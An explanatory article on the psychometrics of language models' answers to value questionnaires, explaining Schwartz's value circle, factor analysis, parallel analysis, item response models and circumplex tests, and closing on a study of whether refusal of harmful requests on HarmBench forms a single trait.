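# How many dimensions underlie language models' answers to value questionnaires

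## Value questionnaires, models as respondents, and what a dimension is

A value questionnaire is a list of short statements about what matters in life, which respondents rate on a fixed scale. Psychologists developed these questionnaires to compare people and societies. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and compare the models by their ratings. Once many models have answered, researchers can ask how many separate characteristics are needed to account for the differences between them. Psychologists call such a characteristic a dimension or a factor. A single score per model captures most of the information only if one dimension is enough. Researchers disagree about how many dimensions there are and what they are.

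### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Many of these studies use the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed. Each item (a single question or statement) describes what a person cares about. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: "It is important to him/her to have a good time." Respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) describe a six-point scale with the labels "not like me at all" (1), "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "moderately like me" (4), "like me" (5) and "very much like me" (6). Four of the six points express similarity because people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important, so finer distinctions are useful at that end.

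The PVQ's items never contain the word "value". The researcher infers a respondent's values from the ratings, so the PVQ suits people who have never put their values into words. It comes in several lengths, including a 21-item form for the European Social Survey, a 40-item form and the revised 57-item form (PVQ-RR). In the older and more direct Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives.

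Such a questionnaire needs little adaptation for a model. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, put all 57 items of the PVQ-RR into one prompt and told the model not to explain its reasoning, so it replied with ratings alone. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports 40 self-ratings from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Other studies use a different questionnaire and translate the answers into Schwartz's terms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, did this for 106 models with the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

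The meaning of a rating of 5 is less clear when a model gives it than when a person does. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats a "value" in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses and makes no claim about an inner state behind it. For people, there is evidence that ratings go with behaviour. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists voting, choice of occupation and consumer purchases among the behaviours that value scores predict. For models, the link looks weak so far. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared value profiles from the 40-item PVQ with profiles that a scoring program inferred from the same models' free-text answers to dilemmas, and found a correlation of only 0.04 across 14 model configurations. A dimension found in models' questionnaire answers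 therefore describes those answers, and may not describe how the models respond in other settings.

### Schwartz's theory of values

Schwartz's overview, *Basic Human Values*, defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, guides a person's life and matters more or less than the person's other goals. Schwartz derived ten basic values from what individuals need biologically, what people need to deal with one another, and what groups need to survive. A refined version of the theory divides the same range of values into nineteen.

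| Higher-order group | Basic value | Goal | Division in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-Direction | thinking and acting independently | thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | undivided |
| On the border of openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | pleasure | undivided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | success by society's standards | undivided |
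| Self-enhancement | Power | status, control of people and resources | dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | safety and stability | personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking rules | rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | keeping the customs of a culture or religion | undivided |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | caring; dependability |
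| Self-transcendence | Universalism | tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | concern; nature; tolerance |

Two further values, Face (protecting one's public image) and Humility, sit on borders between groups and bring the total to nineteen.

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last, Universalism, is next to the first, Self-Direction. The order comes from how values conflict or fit together when people act on them. Pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so Achievement conflicts with Benevolence. It also tends to raise a person's standing and authority, so Achievement fits with Power. Seeking novelty undermines old customs, so Stimulation conflicts with Tradition. Tradition and Conformity fit together because both involve giving way to other people's expectations. One action usually affects several values. Schwartz's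 example is going to church, which can express Tradition, Conformity, Security and Benevolence at the expense of Hedonism, Self-Direction and Stimulation. Two oppositions summarise the arrangement: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares values to the colours on a colour circle, which shade into one another and can be divided into few or many segments. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the values more finely because the broad ones sometimes combined concerns that predict different attitudes. In Italy, Spain and Germany, for example, people who cared about the security of society were more likely to see immigration as harmful, but concern for personal security did not predict this view.

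The theory also predicts how people's ratings correlate. If neighbours on the circle are compatible, people who rate a value highly should tend to rate its neighbours highly and its opposite low. This pattern of correlations is called a circumplex. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the prediction with PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. On a map of the pooled data that places values close together when their scores correlate, the nineteen values fell in the predicted order around the circle. All 49 groups matched the pooled map on its first axis, and 40 matched it on its second.

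That result depends on correcting for differences in how people use the scale. Some rate nearly everything as important, and others stay near the middle. Schwartz recommends removing this difference because the theory concerns the importance of each value relative to the rest. One common way is centring, which means subtracting a respondent's average answer from each of their answers.

### A response matrix and its factors

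Any count of dimensions starts from a response matrix, a table of answers with one row per respondent and one column per item. The invented example below has four models and four items, which are about creativity (Self-Direction), obeying rules (Conformity), caring for close others (Benevolence) and wealth (Power).

| | Creativity | Rules | Care | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
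| Model B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Model C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Model D | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

A correlation measures how far two columns rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (in step). The calculation starts with each answer's deviation from its column average. These deviations are +2, +1, −2 and −1 for Creativity, and −1, −2, +1 and +2 for Rules. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives −8. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations. Both sums are 10, so the divisor is 10 and the correlation is −0.8. Care and Wealth also correlate at −0.8. Every other pair, such as Creativity and Care, correlates at +0.1.

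The four columns thus fall into two opposed pairs that have almost nothing to do with each other. A factor is an unobserved axis that accounts for such a pattern: each model has a position on the axis, and its position pushes its answers to certain items up or down. A loading gives the strength and sign of an item's relation to a factor, and in a simple case like this one it is the correlation between the two. The share of variance explained is the part of all the differences in the matrix that the factor accounts for. One gets it by squaring the factor's loadings and averaging the squares over the items. Principal component analysis, a close and simpler relative of factor analysis, gives these figures for the invented matrix:

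| | Creativity against rules | Care against wealth | High ratings overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Rules | −0.95 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Care | 0 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Wealth | 0 | −0.95 | 0.32 |
| Variance explained | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Models A and B are at the creative end of the creativity–rules axis, and C and D are at the rule-abiding end. On the care–wealth axis, A and C are opposite B and D. The small remaining axis has the same loading on every item and separates A and D, which give higher numbers, from B and C. One can rebuild any cell of the matrix from the column average and the model's positions on these three axes. Model A's 6 for Creativity is the column average of 4, plus 1.5 for its position on the creativity–rules axis, plus 0.5 for its tendency to give higher numbers.

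The computation yields only loadings. The column headings are the analyst's interpretation, chosen by looking at which items load together. Four respondents are also far too few for a real analysis. Chance alone can produce correlations of this size, which is why there are formal tests of how many factors to keep.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

Adding a respondent's answers into one score is valid only if the items all measure one thing. The items in the invented matrix do not. Models A and D both score 17, but A rates creativity and care highest, while D rates rules and wealth highest. Models B and C both score 13 and are opposed in the same way. A and D score higher than B and C only because they tend to give higher ratings, a habit that accounts for a tenth of the variance and has nothing to do with any value.

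Reversing the opposed items before adding, as test designers often do, recovers only some of the differences between respondents. Subtracting Rules and Wealth instead of adding them gives A a score of 7 and D a score of −5, which separates those two. But B and C now tie at 1, although B prefers creativity and wealth and C prefers rules and care. Reversing works when the items measure one dimension but point in different directions along it. With two dimensions, any single score will leave some differences out. Researchers who use the PVQ-RR on people score each value or higher-order group separately and do not compute a total, as *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* notes.

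For real language models, researchers have proposed four structures:

- A single general trait underlies most items, so that one score per model captures most of the differences.
- Models differ along Schwartz's circle, with the same compatible neighbours and conflicting opposites as in people.
- Most differences come from a shared response tendency, a habit such as refusing to answer or giving socially approved answers, which affects many items whatever value they concern.
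- Models have several value factors of their own, which match the human ones only in part.

These proposals can overlap. For example, the invented matrix contains both a response tendency and two value axes of the kind Schwartz's theory predicts. The proposals also depend on whether each row of the matrix represents a model, a persona the model plays, or one of many repeated runs.

### Average profile and structure of differences

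Much of the published research on the values of language models reports which values models rate highest on average. This average profile is the bottom row of the invented matrix, and a factor analysis does not describe it. If every model had rated Care one point lower, the average for Care would fall from 4 to 3, but each model's deviation from the average would stay the same, and so would every correlation and loading. Rozen and colleagues call value rankings first-order statistics and correlations between values second-order statistics.

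In human data, two values can be closely related and still differ widely in average importance. In the 49 cultural groups of Schwartz and Cieciuch, Achievement and the dominance side of Power are neighbours on the circle, which means that people who care more than others about success also tend to care more than others about dominance. Yet after centring, the median group average was 0.08 for Achievement and −1.40 for dominance, the lowest of all nineteen values.

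The average profile of models is fairly well documented. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports similar profiles across 44 models, with a few exceptions; most put Benevolence, Security and Self-Direction first. Zhang and colleagues found that their 106 models clustered at the edge of the range of human value profiles, and that the closed commercial models clustered most tightly. The order of the values varies with the task. Chetvergov and colleagues found that Conformity and Benevolence ranked highest when models rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, while Self-Direction and Conformity ranked highest when models had to choose between two. These findings don't establish how many dimensions there are, because models that share a top value can still differ along one dimension or several.

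The dimensions are harder to find because models answer so similarly. An item that every model rates 6 has no variation, so it can't correlate with other items and contributes nothing to a factor analysis, even if it clearly reveals a shared priority. In *AdAEM*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing value tests for models have this problem because their questions are so generic or so familiar from training data that they register only what the models have in common. When nearly all models agree on an item, its correlations depend on the few that don't, so adding or dropping a handful of unusual models can change which factors the analysis finds.

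## How the number and shape of dimensions are tested

Analysts usually decide first how many factors to keep, then work out which items load on them, and then test whether the answers fit a particular shape, such as Schwartz's circle. Psychologists developed these methods for samples of hundreds or thousands of people. Studies of language models often have far fewer respondents, which makes some of the methods less reliable.

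### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

Principal component analysis starts from the correlations between items and splits the items' variance into components, the largest first. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of its squared loadings over the items. Every item contributes one unit of variance, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of items. In the invented matrix of four items, the components that account for 45%, 45% and 10% of the variance have eigenvalues of 1.8, 1.8 and 0.4.

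An old rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single item does. This tends to keep too many components because, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains, sampling error raises some eigenvalues above 1 even when no factor underlies them. Some analysts instead plot the eigenvalues and look for the point where the curve flattens (the scree test), but the result depends heavily on the analyst's judgment.

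Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, takes its cutoff from random data. The analyst generates many random matrices the same size as the real one and calculates the eigenvalues of each. Starting with the largest, the analyst keeps each real eigenvalue that exceeds the eigenvalue of the same rank in nearly all the random matrices, usually 95% of them, and stops at the first that doesn't. According to *Risky Business*, studies that compare the methods consistently favour parallel analysis over both the eigenvalue rule and the scree test.

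*Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* gives a worked case, with 778 people who answered a ten-item attitude scale:

| Eigenvalue | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 5.139 | 1.179 | 0.872 |
| 95% cutoff from random data | 1.229 | 1.163 | 1.116 |

Parallel analysis keeps two components, although the second exceeds the threshold by only 0.016. The first accounts for 51% of the variance, and that figure alone might suggest that the scale measures one thing.

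Different versions of parallel analysis can give different numbers of dimensions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the scores of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which are sets of test prompts, not value questionnaires. Parallel analysis based on principal components kept two dimensions, and a version based on factor analysis kept three. The researchers preferred three because, they argued, the component version tends to keep too few, but their firm conclusion was "at least two". *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, however, cites evidence that the component version is often more accurate.

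The same team ran a parallel analysis on the 5,055 individual test items and got 22 components. They treated this as only an upper bound, because the method counts too many components when there are far fewer respondents than items.

### Exploratory factor analysis

Principal components are weighted sums of the items, so they include whatever is peculiar to each item, such as an odd wording or plain chance. Exploratory factor analysis separates this part out. It treats each answer, measured as a deviation from the item's average, as

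answer to item i = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + … + eᵢ

where the Fs are the respondent's positions on the shared factors, the λs are the item's loadings, and eᵢ is the part that no other item shares. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between different items.

Principal component analysis and factor analysis can give different percentages of variance explained for the same data. Suppose four items all correlate with one another at 0.3. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1.9 and accounts for 47.5% of the variance. A single factor with loadings of about 0.55 reproduces every correlation exactly and accounts for 30%. The component's percentage is higher because it includes some variance the items do not share.

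Some researchers choose components deliberately. Locke (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, used components because the two dimensions were meant to summarize the scores, whereas factor analysis treats factors as causes of the scores.

With two or more factors, the loadings are not unique, because the analyst can rotate the axes and the factors will reproduce the correlations between items just as well. Analysts usually choose the rotation that comes closest to simple structure, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the others. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used oblimin, a common oblique method. Their factor for strictness in refusing requests correlated at 0.65 with the factor for handling of harm in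 context, but at only 0.01 with the factor for truthfulness. An orthogonal rotation would have forced both correlations to zero.

Oblique rotation is a sensible default for values, since there is no reason to expect value factors to be independent. But it does not suit items spread all the way around a circle, because wherever the analyst puts the axes, some items lie between them and load on both.

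### Confirmatory factor analysis and fit indices

In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items load on which factors. For example, the PVQ-RR's items on obeying rules might load only on a Conformity factor. The researcher sets all other loadings to zero, estimates the specified ones, and calculates the correlations between items that the model implies. The chi-square statistic (χ²) measures the gap between the implied correlations and the observed ones. It grows with the number of respondents, so in a large sample even a small misfit looks statistically significant.

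Researchers therefore report further indices. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, corrected for sample size:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here N is the number of respondents and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of distinct correlations and variances minus the number of estimated parameters. If χ² is smaller than df, the RMSEA is zero. Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Circumplexes*, fitted a circular model to eight personality scales from 395 students and obtained a χ² of 27.10 with 10 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA is therefore √(17.10/3,940), or about 0.07. The comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1, is the proportion by which the proposed model reduces the misfit of a baseline model in which no items correlate.

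By convention, a good model has a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06. *A Validation Study of the Extended Relevance Scale* traces both figures to a 1999 paper by Hu and Bentler. Some researchers use looser cutoffs. *Interpersonal Personality Measures Show Circumplex Structure Based on New Psychometric Criteria* (Acton and Revelle, 2002) cites 0.08 as a reasonable limit for the RMSEA, and Locke accepts an RMSEA of up to 0.13 and a CFI of 0.90 for strict circular models. A claim that a model "fits" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cutoff the researchers used.

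The indices can also support different conclusions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used them to choose the number of factors in their eight benchmark scores. One factor fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, so three were enough by that index. The RMSEA did not meet the conventional threshold with any number of factors, which they attributed to having only eight scores.

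### Item response models

Ordinary factor analysis models the expected answer as a straight-line function of the respondent's position on a factor. On a short answer scale, that line eventually goes past the lowest and highest possible scores. *State of the psychometric methods* (Bjorner, 2019) illustrates this with a depression item about mood swings, scored from 0 to 4. The line predicts a score below 0 for people with very low depression and above 4 for people with very high depression.

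Item response theory (IRT) replaces the line with a curve that stays within the possible range. For answers with two outcomes, such as yes and no, the standard choice is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(yes) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The respondent's position on the factor is θ. The item's difficulty, b, is the position at which a yes and a no are equally likely. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the probability of a yes rises around that point. A respondent one unit above b has an 88% chance of answering yes if a is 2, and a 62% chance if a is 0.5. A simpler version, the Rasch model, assumes that all items have the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

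For rating scales such as the PVQ's, researchers often use the graded response model. It applies the same curve to each step of the scale:

P(answer is c or higher) = σ(a(θ − b꜀))

A six-point item has one discrimination and five thresholds. For example, an item might have a discrimination of 2, a threshold of −0.5 for answering at least 4, and a threshold of 0.5 for answering at least 5. A respondent at 0 then has a 73% chance of answering at least 4 and a 27% chance of answering at least 5, so the chance of answering exactly 4 is 46%.

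The extra thresholds are hard to estimate from few respondents. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, had graded scores from 81 language models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They reduced the scores to pass or fail, partly because every additional threshold would have been estimated from the same 81 models. This discarded the finer differences between answers.

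#### From loadings to discriminations

A loading and a discrimination describe the same relation between an item and a factor on different scales. With one factor, the approximate conversion is

a = 1.7λ/√(1 − λ²)

A loading of 0.5 corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.0, a loading of 0.7 to about 1.7, and a loading of 0.9 to about 3.5. These conversions use the constant 1.7, which brings the logistic curve close to the cumulative normal curve. The loading should come from polychoric correlations, which estimate how two items would correlate if respondents could answer on a continuous scale.

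Bjorner checked the conversion on 51 depression items that separate teams had analysed by factor analysis and by IRT. Discriminations converted from the loadings correlated at 0.98 with the direct estimates. For the item "I felt hopeless", the two estimates were 4.20 and 4.46. The mirt package uses the formula in reverse, converting a discrimination *a* into a loading of a/√(1.702² + a²), as *Non-Gaussian Liability Distribution for Depression in the General Population* notes.

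#### Several factors at once

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each respondent a position on every factor and each item a discrimination on every factor:

P(yes) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

The constant d sets how easy the item is overall. A high position on one factor can make up for a low position on another. For rating scales, the graded response model uses the same sum, with one constant per threshold. As in factor analysis, the exploratory form lets every item depend on every factor and does not fix the rotation, while the confirmatory form specifies in advance which items depend on which factors.

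If the factors are uncorrelated, each item can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's length, √(a₁² + a₂² + …), is the item's overall discrimination, and its direction shows which mixture of factors the item measures. An item with discriminations of 1.2 on both of two factors has an overall discrimination of 1.7 and points at 45° to both axes. *A Validation Study of the Extended Relevance Scale* applied this description to 17 items about moral judgement, using samples of 1,560 and 1,380 Americans. Compassion and conformity each formed a separate dimension, while the collectivism items measured a mixture of factors. If values formed a circle, the arrows would be similar in length and point in all directions.

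A bifactor model is a version with one general factor on which all items load, plus narrower factors for groups of items. *Structure of Arabic Scale of Death Anxiety With Chinese College Students* writes it as

answer to item i = aᵢG + bᵢ₁F₁ + bᵢ₂F₂ + … + δᵢ

where G is the general factor, the Fs are the group factors, aᵢ and the bs are loadings, and δᵢ is error. In the usual form each item loads on G and on one group factor. The general factor has to be uncorrelated with the group factors, a condition that *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* counts among the model's defining features. The model is useful here because a general trait and a set of separate values can both be present in the same answers. According to *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, researchers also use it to see how far a one-trait IRT model distorts data that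 have several dimensions, by comparing the loadings on the general factor with those on the group factors.

### Local independence and held-out prediction

All these models assume local independence, which means that answers to different items are unrelated among respondents with the same positions on the factors. If two items still correlate after the analyst accounts for the factors, the model omits a source of correlation, which may be a whole factor or only nearly identical wording in the two items.

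The number of violations an analyst finds depends on the method and its cutoff. In the 51 depression items that Bjorner reviewed, factor analysis flagged 6 as locally dependent, IRT flagged 14 and a Rasch analysis flagged 16. The other two methods also flagged all 6 items from the factor analysis. Bjorner attributes much of the disagreement to different thresholds for what counts as an important violation.

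Another way to compare models is to test how well they predict answers left out of the fitting. Extra factors always allow a closer fit to the data used for estimation, even if they capture only noise, but they should improve predictions of left-out answers only if they capture something real. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted each model to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual answer. A lower log-loss means better predictions.

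| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One dimension, equal discriminations | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with an added guessing parameter | 0.322 |
| Two dimensions, exploratory | 0.287 |
| Three to ten dimensions, exploratory | 0.282–0.285 |
| Three dimensions, fixed by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, fixed by type of harm | 0.255 |

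The drop from 0.470 to 0.287 makes the evidence against one dimension look stronger than it is. The one-dimensional model with equal discriminations is a restricted form of the two-parameter model, yet it predicted much better, so the two-parameter fit was evidently poor. The fairer comparison is between the best one-dimensional model, at 0.322, and the three-dimensional model, at 0.258. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct answer rises from 72% to 77%, a modest improvement that appeared in all five splits. The results do not settle the number of dimensions, because the exploratory models predict about equally well with anywhere from two to ten.

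Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid whole language models instead of single answers, which tests whether the dimensions carry over to new respondents. The log-likelihood of the hidden answers, where higher is better, rose by 14,718 with the second dimension, 6,794 with the third and 2,286 with the fourth. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter, was best with two dimensions. Both designs are weaker tests when a hidden respondent has a close relative in the remaining data.

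### Why a circle needs two factors

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. So if four items are split into two pairs, multiplying the two pairs' correlations must give the same result for every split. The invented matrix breaks this rule, so no set of loadings on a single factor can produce it. Pairing Creativity with Rules and Care with Wealth gives −0.8 × −0.8 = 0.64, while pairing Creativity with Care and Rules with Wealth gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

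The same is true of any full circle. Each point on a circle has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, which serve as the item's loadings on two uncorrelated factors. Items at 45° and 315° are a quarter of the circle apart and uncorrelated, but both load 0.71 on the first factor, so they look interchangeable if only that factor is kept.

Two factors are necessary for a circle but don't guarantee one, because the items might sit in separate clusters along the two axes. The Personality Project, a website on personality research, quotes requirements for a circle from a 2004 paper by Acton and Revelle. Some items must lie between the axes, ideally evenly spaced. All items should be equally far from the centre, and no rotation should describe them better than any other.

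### Tests of a circle

Schwartz and Cieciuch used multidimensional scaling to produce the map on which they found the nineteen values in their predicted order. Pellert and colleagues point out that Schwartz's theory and questionnaires developed in close connection with this technique. Scaling produces a map whatever the data look like, and researchers have often judged by eye whether such plots are circular, which Acton and Revelle call the "eyeball test".

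A stricter check uses the order of the correlations. On a circle of eight scales, neighbours should correlate most highly, followed by scales 90° apart, then scales 135° apart, then opposites. This gives 288 predictions. Locke tested them on eight scales that describe how people in an organisation treat one another, and 283 held. The usual index, the share of predictions that held minus the share that failed, was 0.97. But Locke had picked the items from a larger pool partly for their positions around the circle, and used the same data for the test, so a good result was likely.

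Michael Browne's circular model, published in 1992, goes further and predicts the size of each correlation from the angle between two items:

ρ(angle) = β₀ + β₁cos(angle) + β₂cos(2 × angle) + …

The βs are not negative and add up to 1. The observed correlation is ρ multiplied by a factor for each item that allows for noise. The analyst estimates the angles, or fixes them at equal spacing, and judges the result by the usual fit indices. *Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations* notes that this tests a more specific hypothesis than scaling does. In that study of people's life goals, the scaling map looked circular, and Browne's model had a CFI of 0.937 and an RMSEA of 0.104. This fit is acceptable by Locke's cutoffs but too weak by the general ones.

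Acton and Revelle directly tested whether one rotation is better than another, which neither the order of the correlations nor Browne's model does. They turned the axes in steps and measured how much the loadings' closeness to simple structure changed. It should hardly change if the variables form a circle. They applied this and other tests to five interpersonal questionnaires in seven samples. None of the questionnaires had a preferred rotation, but two failed the test of equal spacing. In the simulations behind these tests, one rotation test detected a true circle 31% of the time with raw answers and almost always after centring.

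### Eight items with and without a general factor

Suppose eight items lie on a circle at intervals of 45° and contain no noise. The correlation between two items is the cosine of the angle between them, and each item's loadings on the two factors are the cosine and sine of its angle. The squared cosines of the eight angles add up to 4, and so do the squared sines, so the first two eigenvalues are both 4 and the other six are 0.

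If we add a general factor that supplies half of each item's variance, and the circle supplies the other half, every item loads √0.5, or 0.71, on the general factor, and its two circle loadings are multiplied by 0.71. The general factor's eigenvalue is 8 × 0.5 = 4, and each circle factor's is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The correlations become 0.5 + 0.5cos(angle), which is Browne's formula with β₀ and β₁ both equal to 0.5.

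| Angle between items | Circle alone | Circle plus general factor |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.15 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

No negative correlations remain, and an analyst who expected opposed values to correlate negatively might conclude that the circle had gone. Yet the order of the correlations has not changed, so all 288 predictions still hold, and a scaling method that uses only their order would draw the same map. The first component accounts for 50% of the variance in both cases. It would also be 50% if a single factor lay behind the answers and the rest were noise:

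| Source of the answers | Eigenvalues | First component |
|---|---|---|
| Circle alone | 4, 4, then 0 | 50% |
| General factor plus circle | 4, 2, 2, then 0 | 50% |
| One factor plus noise | 4, then seven of 0.57 | 50% |

A first component that explains 50% of the variance is therefore compatible with an intact circle, and only the later eigenvalues distinguish the three cases. An analyst who stopped after the first component of the mixed case and converted its loadings would get a discrimination of 1.7 for all eight items, which is respectable and would not reveal the circle. A check of local independence would reveal it, because neighbouring items still correlate at 0.71 and opposite items at −1 among respondents at the same point on the general factor.

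Both kinds of circle occur in human questionnaires. The eight personality scales of Yik and Russell had eigenvalues of 3.21, 3.00 and 0.60, with no sign of a general factor. *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems* (Weide, Scheuble and Beauducel, 2021) examines eight scales of difficulties with other people in 822 respondents. In Browne's model, the lowest correlation, between opposite scales, was 0.001, almost exactly what the mixed example gives. A bifactor model with a general factor and two circle factors described the scales well. Some researchers have treated the general factor as a habit of answering and removed it, while Weide and colleagues interpret it as a general tendency to feel distress in relationships. The correlations among the scales can't show which interpretation is right, so the team also examined how the factor related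 to other traits, such as neuroticism.

Parallel analysis can fail to detect the circle when the general factor is stronger. If the general factor accounts for 80% of each item's variance, the first three eigenvalues are 6.4, 0.8 and 0.8. In random data the second and third of eight eigenvalues are above 1, so the component version of parallel analysis would keep only one dimension. The circle would still be complete, and the correlations would still fall steadily with distance around it, from 0.94 between neighbours to 0.60 between opposites.

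## The view that one trait is enough

When one factor accounts for most of the variance, as in the last of these examples, many researchers would report only one score per language model. Most researchers who do this study ability or safety. The best evidence on whether one scale is enough also comes from tests that models can pass or fail, so the arguments apply only partly to values.

### What a one-trait value score claims

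In a one-trait model, every answer depends on the respondent's position on a single scale, apart from noise. A higher position can raise the ratings of some items and lower those of others, so models at the high end might rate care highly and wealth low. But ranking the models by their ratings on any item must give the same order or its exact reverse. The invented matrix breaks this rule. Model A rates both creativity and care higher than Model D does, so the two ratings would have to rise together along the scale. But Model B rates creativity higher and care lower than Model C does, so one rating would have to rise as the other falls.

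If one trait is enough to explain a model's answers to the PVQ, then once we know the model's position on that trait, also knowing its answers about helping friends doesn't help us predict its answers about tradition or excitement. A weaker version of the view is that other traits exist, but their effects are too small to matter.

The closest existing example is *Raising the Bar* (2024), which uses an adaptive test to estimate a model's "value conformity". When a model passes most of the current questions easily, a generator writes new ones that better match its level. Such a score measures how far a model conforms to a set of values, but not which of those values it prioritizes, which is the subject of Schwartz's theory.

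### Why researchers use a single scale

One trait is also practical because many decisions require ranking models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, so it needs one quality figure for each of 782 models. No single benchmark covers them all, so the index uses a capability score estimated from the pattern of results across benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise puts models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale.

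People who design shorter tests make the same assumption. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes each model by a single ability and uses it to choose the next question. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extended the method to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that most applications of IRT use one dimension by default.

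The shortage of respondents is also a statistical reason to use one trait. The precision of an item's parameters depends mainly on how many different models answer it. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model again may reduce noise but does not add a respondent. Every extra dimension adds another discrimination per item and another position per model to estimate, and even one discrimination per item can be hard to estimate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked the 25 most discriminating items using half of their models, those items kept only 28% to 38% of their discrimination in the other half, unless the fitting method limited extreme values.

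Supporters can also cite the size of the first factor, though this is weak evidence because a circle with a general factor can produce a first component just as large. In the eight safety benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, the first factor explains 47% of the variance.

All current language models first learn to predict internet text. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) hypothesise that this shared objective dominates performance on very different benchmarks, despite the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If so, one ability may be enough to describe models' performance, even though describing human performance usually takes several.

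A shared objective explains what models have in common, but factor analysis describes how they differ. The argument works only if models differ mainly in how well they meet the objective. That is plausible for exam questions, where a better predictor should get more answers right, but much less plausible for value statements, which have no right answer and for which later training may matter more than the first stage of training.

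### A direct test on harmful requests

In the most direct test of a single scale, Stewart and colleagues asked whether "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests, is one attribute. This is a favourable case for the one-trait view, because developers train models specifically to refuse such requests.

Their data came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five have datasets that could measure harmful refusal, but three of these were saturated: models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, remained. Two language models had judged each response on a five-point scale, and the team counted a response as a pass only if both gave it the top mark. After they dropped two items, the response matrix had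 81 models and 398 items of three types:

- 199 standard items, which ask for something harmful directly
- 99 contextual items, which embed the request in a longer scenario
- 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text

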